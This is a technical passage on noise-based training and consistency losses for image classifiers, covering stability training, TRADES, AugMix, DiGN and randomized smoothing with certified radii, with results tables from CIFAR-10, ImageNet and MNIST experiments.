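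A low noisy loss guarantees a low noisy error. When the classifier is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least $\ln2$. The noisy error therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by $\ln2$. For example, an average loss of 0.05 limits the noisy error to 7.2%.

The noisy loss sets no such limit on the clean error. Noise at $\sigma=0.25$ almost never moves a CIFAR-10 image by less than 13 units, so a classifier could be wrong everywhere within 10 units of each clean image and still be right on practically all noisy copies. Its noisy loss would be close to zero and its clean accuracy would be zero. Trained networks usually generalise from noisy images to clean ones, but the loss does not control how well. A loss can target clean accuracy directly by comparing the label with the clean prediction. Stability training does this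 and adds a consistency term whose weight the experimenter chooses.

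## Losses that set the weight on consistency

Noise training fixes the balance between fit and consistency, because both terms come out of a single cross-entropy. Another family of losses computes the consistency term separately and multiplies it by a chosen weight:

$$\text{loss}=\text{fit}+\lambda\times\text{consistency}.$$

These losses differ mainly in what their fit and consistency terms compare. The fit term compares the label with either the prediction on the clean input or the predictions on noisy copies. The consistency term compares each prediction on a noisy copy with either the prediction on the clean input or an average of several predictions.

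### Stability training

Stability training uses the clean prediction in both terms. For classification, Zheng and colleagues minimise

$$-\ln F_y(x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_k F_k(x)\ln F_k(x+\delta).$$

In each training step, the program adds Gaussian noise to every image in a batch and runs the network on both the clean and the noisy copies. It computes the first term from the clean prediction and the label, and the second from the two predictions. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum. Running the network on both copies doubles the computation, so Zheng and colleagues first trained without the second term and then used the full loss to fine-tune only the last few layers.

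The paper calls the second term a KL divergence, but the formula is the cross-entropy between the clean and noisy predictions. This equals $\mathrm{KL}(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta))$ plus the entropy of the clean prediction. In the earlier cat example, the KL divergence of 0.226 and the clean prediction's entropy of 0.325 add up to a cross-entropy of 0.551. The entropy term penalises an unsure clean prediction even when the noise doesn't change the prediction.

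The exact split of cross-entropy holds for any reference distribution, including the clean prediction. If $G$ is the normalised geometric mean of the noisy predictions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,G\big)+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(G\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big).$$

The last term is the disagreement among noisy copies, which noise training also penalises. The term before it, which noise training lacks, is the gap between the clean prediction and the average noisy one. In stability training, the network learns the label only from the clean image, and this extra term trains it to give the same answer on the noisy copies.

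Stability training avoided the underfitting that Zheng and colleagues had seen with plain noise training. Its image-ranking score was 7,368, slightly above the 7,312 without noise. On ImageNet, it left accuracy on the original photographs almost unchanged (77.9%, compared with 77.8%) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed ones from 61.1% to 67.9%. The test images were compressed, shrunk or cropped, so these scores do not measure performance under Gaussian noise.

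Laermann and colleagues tested stability training under Gaussian noise, on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a baseline network for 30 passes through the data, then continued for 10 more with either stability training or ordinary augmentation. Augmentation that always added noise beat stability training only near $\sigma=0.05$, the noise level they used to select the best models. It did worse at other levels, and its worst settings greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Leaving half of the training images clean lessened this damage but also lowered peak accuracy.

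The difference was larger when the test distortion was new to the network. After training on shrunken and re-enlarged images, the best augmented network scored nearly 10% below the baseline on compressed images, while stability training caused no loss. With both methods, training stopped at the point of best accuracy on undistorted validation images, which should have limited the loss of clean accuracy.

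Laermann and colleagues also tried averaging the KL divergence in both directions. This helped with rotations, where neither copy is the obvious original. With the worst settings, however, the symmetric version, unlike the one-directional one, fell below the baseline on unrotated images.

### TRADES and the boundary error

TRADES uses the same kind of loss with an attack in place of the noise. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the robust error, the share of inputs on which some perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ causes a mistake. They split it exactly:

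$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. Robust error is the ordinary error plus this boundary error. Nothing is subtracted for mistakes that a perturbation would correct, because an attacker can leave those inputs unchanged. The boundary error is at most the share of all inputs, right or wrong, that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Measuring this larger share requires no labels, so a label-free consistency term can stand in for the boundary error.

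Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss for several classes as

$$-\ln F_y(x)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big).$$

They note that the TRADES paper reverses the two predictions in the divergence, but that its published code uses this order. The weight also needs care when comparing papers, because $\lambda$ divides a quantity inside the consistency term in the original two-class formula, so a smaller value puts more emphasis on consistency.

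Each training step first searches for the perturbation that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the clean input, then updates the weights once. PGD can do this search without using the label. Replacing the maximum over perturbations with an average over Gaussian noise turns the loss into stability training with a KL term, and each step then draws a random perturbation instead of searching for one.

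The random perturbations can be much longer than the attacks. Carmon and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so their length is at most 1.74, while noise at $\sigma=0.25$ has a length of about 13.9.

An example from the TRADES paper shows how much the type of perturbation matters. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack. With enough weight on consistency, the TRADES loss is lower for the constant classifier.

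Gaussian noise does not create this conflict here. Away from the ends of the interval, it blurs the stripes but never changes which label is more probable at any point. At $\sigma=\varepsilon/2$, the striped classifier gets about 62% of noisy inputs right, compared with 50% for the constant classifier. Too much weight on consistency under noise can still lower both clean and noisy accuracy, because a large enough weight favours the constant classifier.

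### AugMix and an average that includes the clean prediction

Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, also apply the fit term to the clean image, but they compare three predictions with their common average:

$$-\ln F_y(x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(F(x),F(x'),F(x'')\big).$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and $x'$ and $x''$ are two altered copies of the image. To make a copy, the program runs the image through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels. It blends the three results with random weights, then blends the mixture with the original image. Each training step runs the network on the original and both copies. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing two predictions worked less well than comparing three, and that adding a fourth helped little.

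For three predictions, this divergence is at most $\ln3\approx1.10$, so a few images whose predictions change completely cannot dominate the loss the way they could with KL divergence.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and fog, none of which were used in training. The average error of four networks on distorted CIFAR-10 images fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with the method, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. The gain comes from combining varied copies with the consistency term.

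A variant called RobustAugMix replaces one of the altered copies in the consistency term with an attacked image. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, argue that it keeps clean accuracy high but lowers adversarial accuracy. They keep its consistency term but compute the fit term, which teaches the network the label, on the attacked image instead of the clean one. On mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images, they report that their method is more robust to attacks than the others they tested and that its clean accuracy remains high.

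### Diverse noise levels

DiGN applies stability training at many noise levels. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, use the loss

$$-\ln F_y(x)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is equally likely to take any value from zero to $\sigma_{\max}$. For each noisy copy, the program first draws a noise level and then draws the noise. It compares the prediction on each copy with the clean prediction and averages the divergences, and a couple of copies per image are enough in practice. The varying level is meant to stop the network from adapting to one particular strength of noise.

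For weak noise, the consistency term reduces to the gradient penalty of noise training. The label-dependent curvature term is missing because the clean prediction now plays the part of the label and matches itself exactly. Averaging over the noise levels gives

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\sum_kF_k(x)\,\lVert\nabla\ln F_k(x)\rVert^2.$$

On CIFAR-10, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis use $\lambda=0.2$ and $\sigma_{\max}=0.2$. To this approximation, their gradient penalty is a fifth of the penalty in plain noise training over the same range of noise levels.

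They compared DiGN with that plain version, using the same kind of network. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and, after the slash, on images with Gaussian noise of five strengths:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 / 48.1 | 75.8 / 21.4 | 59.1 / 22.0 |
| Noise training, varied levels | 91.6 / 90.1 | 67.8 / 65.3 | 51.3 / 38.0 |
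| DiGN | 93.6 / 91.1 | 72.8 / 68.6 | 56.0 / 39.9 |
| AugMix | 94.9 / 80.2 | 76.4 / 47.8 | 60.4 / 28.8 |

On all three datasets, DiGN recovers more than half of the clean accuracy that noise training loses, and does better on noisy images. The scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the final version of each network by its clean accuracy on the test set and tuned DiGN's settings for accuracy on noisy images.

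Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis credit the consistency term with the improvement over noise training. But DiGN also computes the fit term on clean images instead of noisy ones, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. Using clean images is a plausible cause of the gain in clean accuracy, since the fit term then compares the label directly with the prediction on the clean image.

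Adding AugMix's consistency term to the DiGN loss eliminated the drop in clean accuracy. With a wider network on CIFAR-10, the combined loss reached 95.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 94.5% for ordinary training and 94.3% for DiGN alone. On several kinds of non-Gaussian noise, it reached 92.7%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training and 91.8% for DiGN alone. On CIFAR-100, the combined loss also beat ordinary training on both clean and noisy images.

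### Comparing noisy predictions with their mean

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, keep the noise-training loss as the fit term and compare each noisy prediction with the arithmetic mean $\bar F$ of the noisy predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln F_y(x+\delta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k\bar F_k\ln F_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

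In one training step, the program makes two noisy copies of each image, runs the network on both and averages the two predictions. It then computes the cross-entropy of each prediction with the label and with the average, and doesn't use the clean image in the loss.

The second term is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar F\,\|\,F(x+\delta))$ plus the entropy of $\bar F$. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other, so that $\bar F=(0.7,\,0.3)$. The average KL divergence is 0.118 and the entropy is 0.611, for a total of 0.729. For these predictions, the consistency term already in the noise-training loss is 0.112, which is close to the KL part. Adding only the KL part with weight $\lambda$ would therefore nearly match raising the weight of that consistency term from 1 to $1+\lambda$.

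The loss is meant for classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an input. At $\sigma=0.5$, a certified radius of 1 requires the winning class to get at least 97.7% of the votes. If the network makes the same prediction on every copy, the predicted class gets all the votes, whatever the true label is. Jeong and Shin use this to bound the share of images that are classified correctly but with too small a radius, much as TRADES bounds the boundary error.

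Their CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma=0.5$ include two more elaborate methods. SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the average noisy prediction, and MACER trains the network to increase an estimate of the certified radius. The table shows the percentage of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the given value. The radius 0 column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images. The average radius counts wrong answers as zero.

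| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 0.525 |
| With consistency, λ = 10 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 0.725 |
| With consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 0.737 |
| Stability training, λ = 2 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 23.9 | 9.6 | 0.521 |
| SmoothAdv, standard settings | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 0.689 |
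| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 0.717 |
| MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 0.691 |

Going from noise training to $\lambda=10$ lowers accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 0 and raises it by 14.4 points at radius 1. Doubling the weight to 20 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by another 5.8 points and raises it at radius 1 by only 1.4. Under noise training, the correct class evidently already had a majority for many images, but not a large enough one, and a moderate weight mainly enlarges those majorities. The CIFAR-10 figures come from single training runs, so the 0.9-point difference is less certain than the larger ones.

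The drop in accuracy also depends on the noise level. With $\lambda=20$, accuracy at radius 0 falls by 0.7 points at $\sigma=0.25$, 6.7 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 3.4 at $\sigma=1$. On handwritten digits at $\sigma=0.25$, the same weight raises accuracy at radius 0 from 99.2% to 99.5%. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, a weight of 10 lowers accuracy from 57% to 54% and raises certified accuracy at radius 1 from 37% to 41%, measured on 500 images.

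The extra noisy copy nearly doubled the training time on CIFAR-10, from 4.6 to 8.7 hours. MACER took 14.1 hours and SmoothAdv 23.1. More copies made little difference to the average radius, which on handwritten digits at $\sigma=1$ was 1.750 with two copies and 1.771 with eight.

Stability training did no better than noise training in this comparison. Jeong and Shin attribute this to the extra term $\mathrm{KL}(F(x)\,\|\,G)$, which requires the network to do well on both the clean image and its noisy copies, while the vote depends only on the predictions for the noisy copies. At $\sigma=0.5$, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 28 units from the clean one, and the network devotes part of its capacity to a clean prediction that the vote hardly ever uses.

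*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that stability training combined with noise at prediction time generally worked better than Gaussian augmentation. Its smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, a seven-layer convolutional network, had an accuracy of 80.5%, with 65.6% certified at a radius of about 0.14. Jeong and Shin also found that, on handwritten digits, stability training gave a slightly larger average radius than noise training at all three noise levels. The disagreement is therefore about harder images, where the network, the noise level and $\lambda$ could all matter.

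### When the weight is too large

A KL consistency term is zero whenever the predictions are the same, even if their confidence is low. With ten classes, the uniform prediction therefore has a loss of 2.303 at any $\lambda$, all from the fit term, while the penalty for differing predictions grows in proportion to $\lambda$. At $\lambda=100$, a network that distinguishes the classes has a lower loss than the uniform prediction only if its average KL term is below 0.023.

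Moving predictions towards a uniform distribution over the classes also lowers the KL term without making the answers more consistent. Halving all the logits cuts a small KL divergence to roughly a quarter, but the largest logit on each noisy copy stays the largest, so the classifier's answers and the vote don't change.

The entropy of the mean prediction penalises this shortcut. For example, on a two-class problem, one network might predict 0.5 on both noisy copies, while another predicts 0.99 and 0.95 for the same class. The KL term is zero for the unsure network and 0.009 for the confident one. Adding the entropy brings the totals to 0.693 and 0.144, so the confident network now has the lower loss.

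Jeong and Shin compared the two versions on handwritten digits at $\sigma=1$. With $\lambda=20$, the average certified radius was 1.713 for KL alone and 1.750 with the entropy included, compared with 1.620 for noise training. Penalizing squared differences between two noisy predictions gave 1.677. At larger weights, KL and squared error both did worse, and they observed that the classifiers' predictions often moved too close to uniform.

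However, the entropy term does not depend on the label either. It is zero if the network is certain of the same class for every image. The effect appears suddenly as $\lambda$ increases:

| λ | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at radius 2 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 32.6% | 1.620 |
| 1 | 96.0% | 38.7% | 1.707 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 42.7% | 1.743 |
| 20 | 92.5% | 44.2% | 1.750 |
| 30 | 87.4% | 45.6% | 1.713 |
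| 35 | 81.6% | 45.3% | 1.654 |
| 40 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 0.432 |

At $\lambda=40$, accuracy is 11.3% at every radius tested, as expected from a network that gives the same digit for every image. Dividing the average radius by the accuracy gives about 3.8 per correct answer, which is the largest radius the certification procedure can return at this noise level. The classifier's predictions are therefore almost perfectly consistent, although most of them are wrong.

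A rough calculation shows why the loss allows this. With ten equally common classes and $\lambda=40$, the best constant prediction puts about 99.7% of the probability on one class and has a total loss of about 8.3. To do better, a network that classifies the digits has to keep its consistency term, including the entropy, below about 0.2 before it is multiplied by $\lambda$. Under heavy noise many digits are ambiguous, so their predictions either vary with the noise or stay uncertain, and both raise this term.

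Training with KL alone was less prone to this collapse. At $\lambda=100$, the classifier still labeled 92.7% of the digits correctly, because a nearly uniform prediction can keep the right class slightly ahead. The entropy term thus gives larger certified radii at moderate weights but increases the risk of collapse when the weight is too large.

In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 tests, stability training, whose loss contains the entropy of the clean prediction, collapsed at much smaller values of $\lambda$. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 11% at all three noise levels once $\lambda$ reached 5, and at $\sigma=1$ it was already down to 17% at $\lambda=2$. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 works well for one of these losses but makes accuracy collapse for another, so values of $\lambda$ are not comparable across losses.

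### Consistency on unlabelled inputs

A consistency term requires only an input and its perturbed copies, so it can be computed for unlabelled images. The network cannot learn from this term which class an image belongs to, but it can learn to make stable predictions on a wider range of images.

Carmon and colleagues combined this idea with guessed labels, which also worked in the staircase problem. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, used it to label 500,000 similar images, and then trained a new network on both sets with a loss that has a fit term and a consistency term. Guessed labels work well here because an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is about 96% accurate on clean images, even though it is not robust.

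With Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.25$ in the consistency term, the extra images raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images from 77.9% to 80.7% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%. Changing $\lambda$, by contrast, usually improves one of these figures at the expense of the other. The consistency term was necessary for robustness. In the adversarial version of the experiment, ordinary training on the same guessed labels gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no resistance to attacks.

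True labels for the extra images would have added little. On photographs of house numbers, Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels of 531,000 additional training images with guesses. Restoring the true labels raised robust accuracy by at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave. In the staircase problem, Raghunathan and colleagues found that training with guessed labels also gave lower error on perturbed inputs than either ordinary or robust training.

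Carmon and colleagues tried using only the consistency term on the unlabelled images, with both attacks and random noise, and found a limited benefit over training on the labelled images alone. Guessed labels gave accuracies 3 to 6 points higher. One likely reason is that a guessed label penalises an unsure or constant prediction on an unlabelled image, while a consistency term alone may not penalise it.

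The unlabelled images also have to resemble the labelled ones. When Carmon and colleagues replaced half of them with random pictures, robustness still improved, but the irrelevant pictures harmed training with noise more than training with attacks. Additional images brought diminishing gains, with the first 100,000 providing about half of the improvement from all 500,000.

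## Voting over noisy copies at prediction time

A noise-trained network can classify an image directly or by a majority vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the image. Voting, usually called randomized smoothing, turns accuracy under random noise into a guarantee against adversarially chosen perturbations. It also changes what clean accuracy measures, because the smoothed classifier is right on a clean image if the correct class wins the vote, regardless of what the network predicts for the clean image itself.

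### From votes to a certified radius

To classify an image $x$, the program makes many copies, adds separately drawn Gaussian noise at level $\sigma$ to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy. If $p$ is above one half, then, as Cohen and colleagues prove, no perturbation shorter than

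$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result of the vote.

The proof identifies the base classifier whose vote a given perturbation changes most. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share $p$ of the votes around $x$, this one has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, at distance $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Moving the image a distance $r$ towards the boundary lowers the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$. With $p=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius $R$ is 0.64, and after a perturbation of length 0.5 the class still has at least 61% of the votes.

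The proof assumes nothing about the network. If we know only $p$, no larger radius can be certified, because the base classifier might have a flat boundary. For a particular classifier, however, the formula can greatly underestimate the true distance. Suppose one class occupies an interval and a second class occupies the rest of the line. If the input is at the interval's centre and 49% of the noisy copies fall inside, the second class wins with 51%, and its certified radius is only $0.025\sigma$. But moving the input in either direction puts even fewer copies inside the interval, so no perturbation changes the prediction.

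The program cannot compute $p$ exactly, so it estimates a lower bound. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to count its votes. They then calculate a bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding $p$. If the class gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.897, and at $\sigma=0.5$ the radius is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 that $p=0.9$ would give. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

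Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. After 100,000 identical answers, the lower bound on $p$ is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$; with 100, the limit is $1.5\sigma$. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image at $\sigma=0.25$, and the program abstained on 12% of images, most of which the full vote would have misclassified.

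Raising the noise level $\sigma$ lengthens the radius directly, but it also usually lowers $p$, which shortens the radius. With $p=0.9$ at $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64, and with $p=0.75$ at $\sigma=1$, it is 0.67. Doubling the noise in this example raises the share of losing votes from 10% to 25% and lengthens the radius by only 0.03. If $p$ had fallen below 0.74, the radius would have become shorter.

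For a flat boundary, the two effects cancel exactly. An image at distance $m$ from the boundary has $p=\Phi(m/\sigma)$, so its radius is $m$ at every noise level. Voting doesn't change a two-class linear classifier's answers either. Any gain or loss from voting therefore comes from curved boundaries and from the different boundaries a network learns when it trains on noisy images.

### Why the base classifier needs noise training

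The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use if the wrong class wins the vote. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that at $\sigma=0.5$ a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained with noise was 63.4% accurate on clean images, while one trained without noise was 8.4% accurate, worse than guessing. On ImageNet the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

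Cohen and colleagues justify noise training in two ways. One is the point made earlier, that an ordinary network has never been trained on images like the noisy copies. The other concerns the loss. The vote succeeds when the base classifier gives the correct label $y$ on most noisy copies, so a natural aim is to maximise the logarithm of the probability of that answer. Counting answers gives no useful gradient, since a small change in the weights usually changes no answer at all. They therefore replace each answer with the network's probability for the correct class, and apply Jensen's inequality:

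$$-\ln\mathbb{E}_\delta\,F_y(x+\delta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[-\ln F_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

The right side is the noise-training loss, which is an upper bound on the left side. Reducing this loss lowers the bound, but the resulting weights may not minimize the left side.

Replacing answers with probabilities is the weaker step. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of an image, that class wins every vote, but the loss is still 0.511, so training keeps raising that probability when it might instead have won votes on other images.

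Even so, a low noisy loss guarantees that the vote is usually right. If the correct class loses the vote on an image, the base classifier is wrong on at least half of that image's noisy copies. The smoothed classifier's error on clean images is therefore at most twice the base classifier's error on noisy copies. For the average loss of 0.05 in the earlier example, the limit is 14.4%. Without voting, there is no such limit. Voting thus removes the gap between noisy training images and clean test images, which is one way noise training can lower clean accuracy.

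### Accuracy as the noise level grows

Voting does not help when noise hides what distinguishes the classes. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 110-layer network at each noise level and voted at the same level. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the vote classified correctly with at least the given radius:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
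| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros come from the limit of $3.8\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.12$ no radius can exceed 0.46, even for an image on which every vote agrees.

Heavier noise improves certified accuracy only at large radii. At radius 1, the networks for $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$ both certify 22% of the images, although the $\sigma=0.5$ network is 19 points more accurate on clean ones. The $\sigma=1$ network certifies more images only beyond that radius. On ImageNet, going from $\sigma=0.5$ to $\sigma=1$ lowers clean accuracy from 57% to 44% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 37% to 33%. But the $\sigma=1$ classifier certifies 19% of images at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3, where the $\sigma=0.5$ classifier certifies none.

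Larger images tolerate more noise per pixel. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier for small images can therefore handle images of twice the width and height at twice the noise level, giving the same answers with twice the certified radius. The doubled radius overstates the gain, since changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a perturbation twice as long when there are four times as many pixels.

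### Separate noise levels for training and voting

Cohen and colleagues used the same noise level in training and voting, but the guarantee does not require this. Pal and Sulam call the training level $\alpha$ and the voting level $\beta$, and ask which $\alpha$ gives the smoothed classifier the lowest error on clean inputs when $\beta$ is fixed. They do not study the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy.

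The theory covers two classes on a bounded set of inputs. It assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for noisy data, though an extension of one theorem allows limited errors in learning. The formula for the best classifier is exact only where the data density is constant.

The effect of training noise on the smoothed classifier's error depends on the interference distance, which is the gap between separate regions of the same class. The first theorem assumes that one class occupies a set of balls, with gaps between them wider than the reach of either the training noise or the voting noise. At a point on the surface of a ball, less than half of the surrounding noise falls inside the ball, so the classifier stops assigning points near the surface to that class. Training on noise shrinks the region assigned to the class around each ball, and voting shrinks it again. No other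 ball is close enough to offset this shrinkage, so any amount of training noise raises the smoothed classifier's error.

When the regions lie close together, noise training can fill the gaps between them before the vote. Pal and Sulam show this with inputs spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. Class 0 occupies the narrow gap from −0.02 to 0.02, which holds 8% of the data, and class 1 occupies the rest. The voting noise is uniform and moves an input by up to 0.465 in either direction, so many copies land outside the range of the data, where the example assigns class 0.

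Without training noise, the regions where the base classifier predicts 1 have a total width of 0.46, and the noise covers a width of 0.93. Class 1 can never get more than $0.46/0.93\approx49.5\%$ of the votes, so the smoothed classifier predicts 0 everywhere and misclassifies 92% of the data. Training noise of up to 0.05 in either direction makes class 1 the more common label inside the gap, so the base classifier predicts 1 on the whole interval. The votes for class 1 at the centre rise to $0.5/0.93\approx53.8\%$, class 1 has the majority everywhere, and the error falls to 8%.

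If the gap widens to 0.06, the same training noise no longer fills it. Class 1 again loses every vote, whether or not the classifier was trained with noise, and the error is 88%.

This sharp change depends partly on what the classifier predicts outside the data. An ordinary classifier has no training inputs there, so it could just as well predict class 1, which would then win the vote without any noise training. Noise training supplies inputs just beyond each end of the data, nearly all of them from class 1. If we weight the labels by the actual data density, the trained classifier predicts class 1 up to 0.05 beyond both ends. Class 1 then wins the vote on most of the interval even with a gap of 0.06, and the error is 16%. In this example, noise training helps both by filling the gap and by providing labeled examples where only noisy copies fall.

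Pal and Sulam also placed discs of radius 10 at random in a square with sides of 100. When they kept the discs at least 3 apart, noise training never lowered the smoothed classifier's error. When they allowed smaller gaps, noise training lowered the error if the voting noise was strong enough.

Pal and Sulam trained networks on real images at many values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and combined each with different values of $\beta$, using 100 noisy copies per image on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10. Training with some noise always lowered the smoothed classifier's error on clean images, and the best $\alpha$ was often different from $\beta$. Pal and Sulam suggest that natural images have small interference distances. The results fit that idea, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a network must train on noisy images to recognise them. The theory leaves out this explanation because it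 assumes perfect learning.

In an earlier test, Cohen and colleagues fixed the voting noise at 0.5 and found that certified accuracy was highest when the training noise was also 0.5, of the levels they tried. Too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much. The two results are compatible because certifying a large radius requires a large majority for the correct class, while clean accuracy only requires that class to get the most votes.

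### Shrinking regions and uneven classes

Voting moves a curved boundary towards the side it curves around. Suppose a class occupies the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. At the corner, the class gets 25% of the votes. Along the diagonal, its share reaches half when each coordinate is $0.54\sigma$, so the corner of its region moves inward by $0.77\sigma$. If the class instead occupies the region where ten coordinates are all positive, the corner moves inward by $4.7\sigma$.

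Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues analyse this shrinking for general shapes in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2021). A ball-shaped region disappears once most noise vectors are longer than its radius. With two classes and a radius of 1, this happens at $\sigma=0.65$ in 3 dimensions and at $\sigma=0.14$ in 50. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball needs a radius of about 13.9 for its class to win the vote even at its centre when $\sigma=0.25$.

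They also calculate that if a class's region lies entirely within the range of the training images (pixels scaled from 0 to 1), no input in it can have a certified radius once $\sigma$ reaches 0.708. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still certifies images at $\sigma=1$, so its regions must extend well beyond that range. Training with noise puts examples there.

Classes with compact regions lose the most accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks trained without noise and measured the accuracy of each class. On CIFAR-10, every class was at least 78% accurate without voting. With voting at $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy fell to zero for at least eight of the ten classes, and the best class had 72%. At $\sigma=0.5$, the best class rose to 98%, but at least eight classes were still at zero.

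Noise training repairs much of this, because it enlarges compact classes. Many of their inputs are close to a boundary, so their noisy copies spread into the neighbouring region and take it over. At $\sigma=0.12$, the range between the worst and best class narrowed from 0–100% to 67–94%. But the enlargement in training doesn't exactly offset the shrinking in the vote, and at high noise levels some classes grow at the expense of others. These are the results for noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks with voting at the same level:

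| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

In one test at $\sigma=1$, voting correctly classified 68% of ships and 22% of cats. Part of this gap would remain even with perfect training, because the noise-optimal classifier sacrifices accuracy on some classes when the noise is strong.

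Mohapatra and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by using more noisy copies of each image per training step, which estimates the average loss more accurately. With 10 copies instead of one, accuracy on the worst class at $\sigma=0.5$ rose from 46% to 51%, while accuracy on the best class stayed at 84%. With 50 copies, accuracy on the worst class fell to zero. They interpret this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise training. The training run may instead have failed, since a better estimate of the same loss should not by itself make the result so much worse.

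### What the average certified radius rewards

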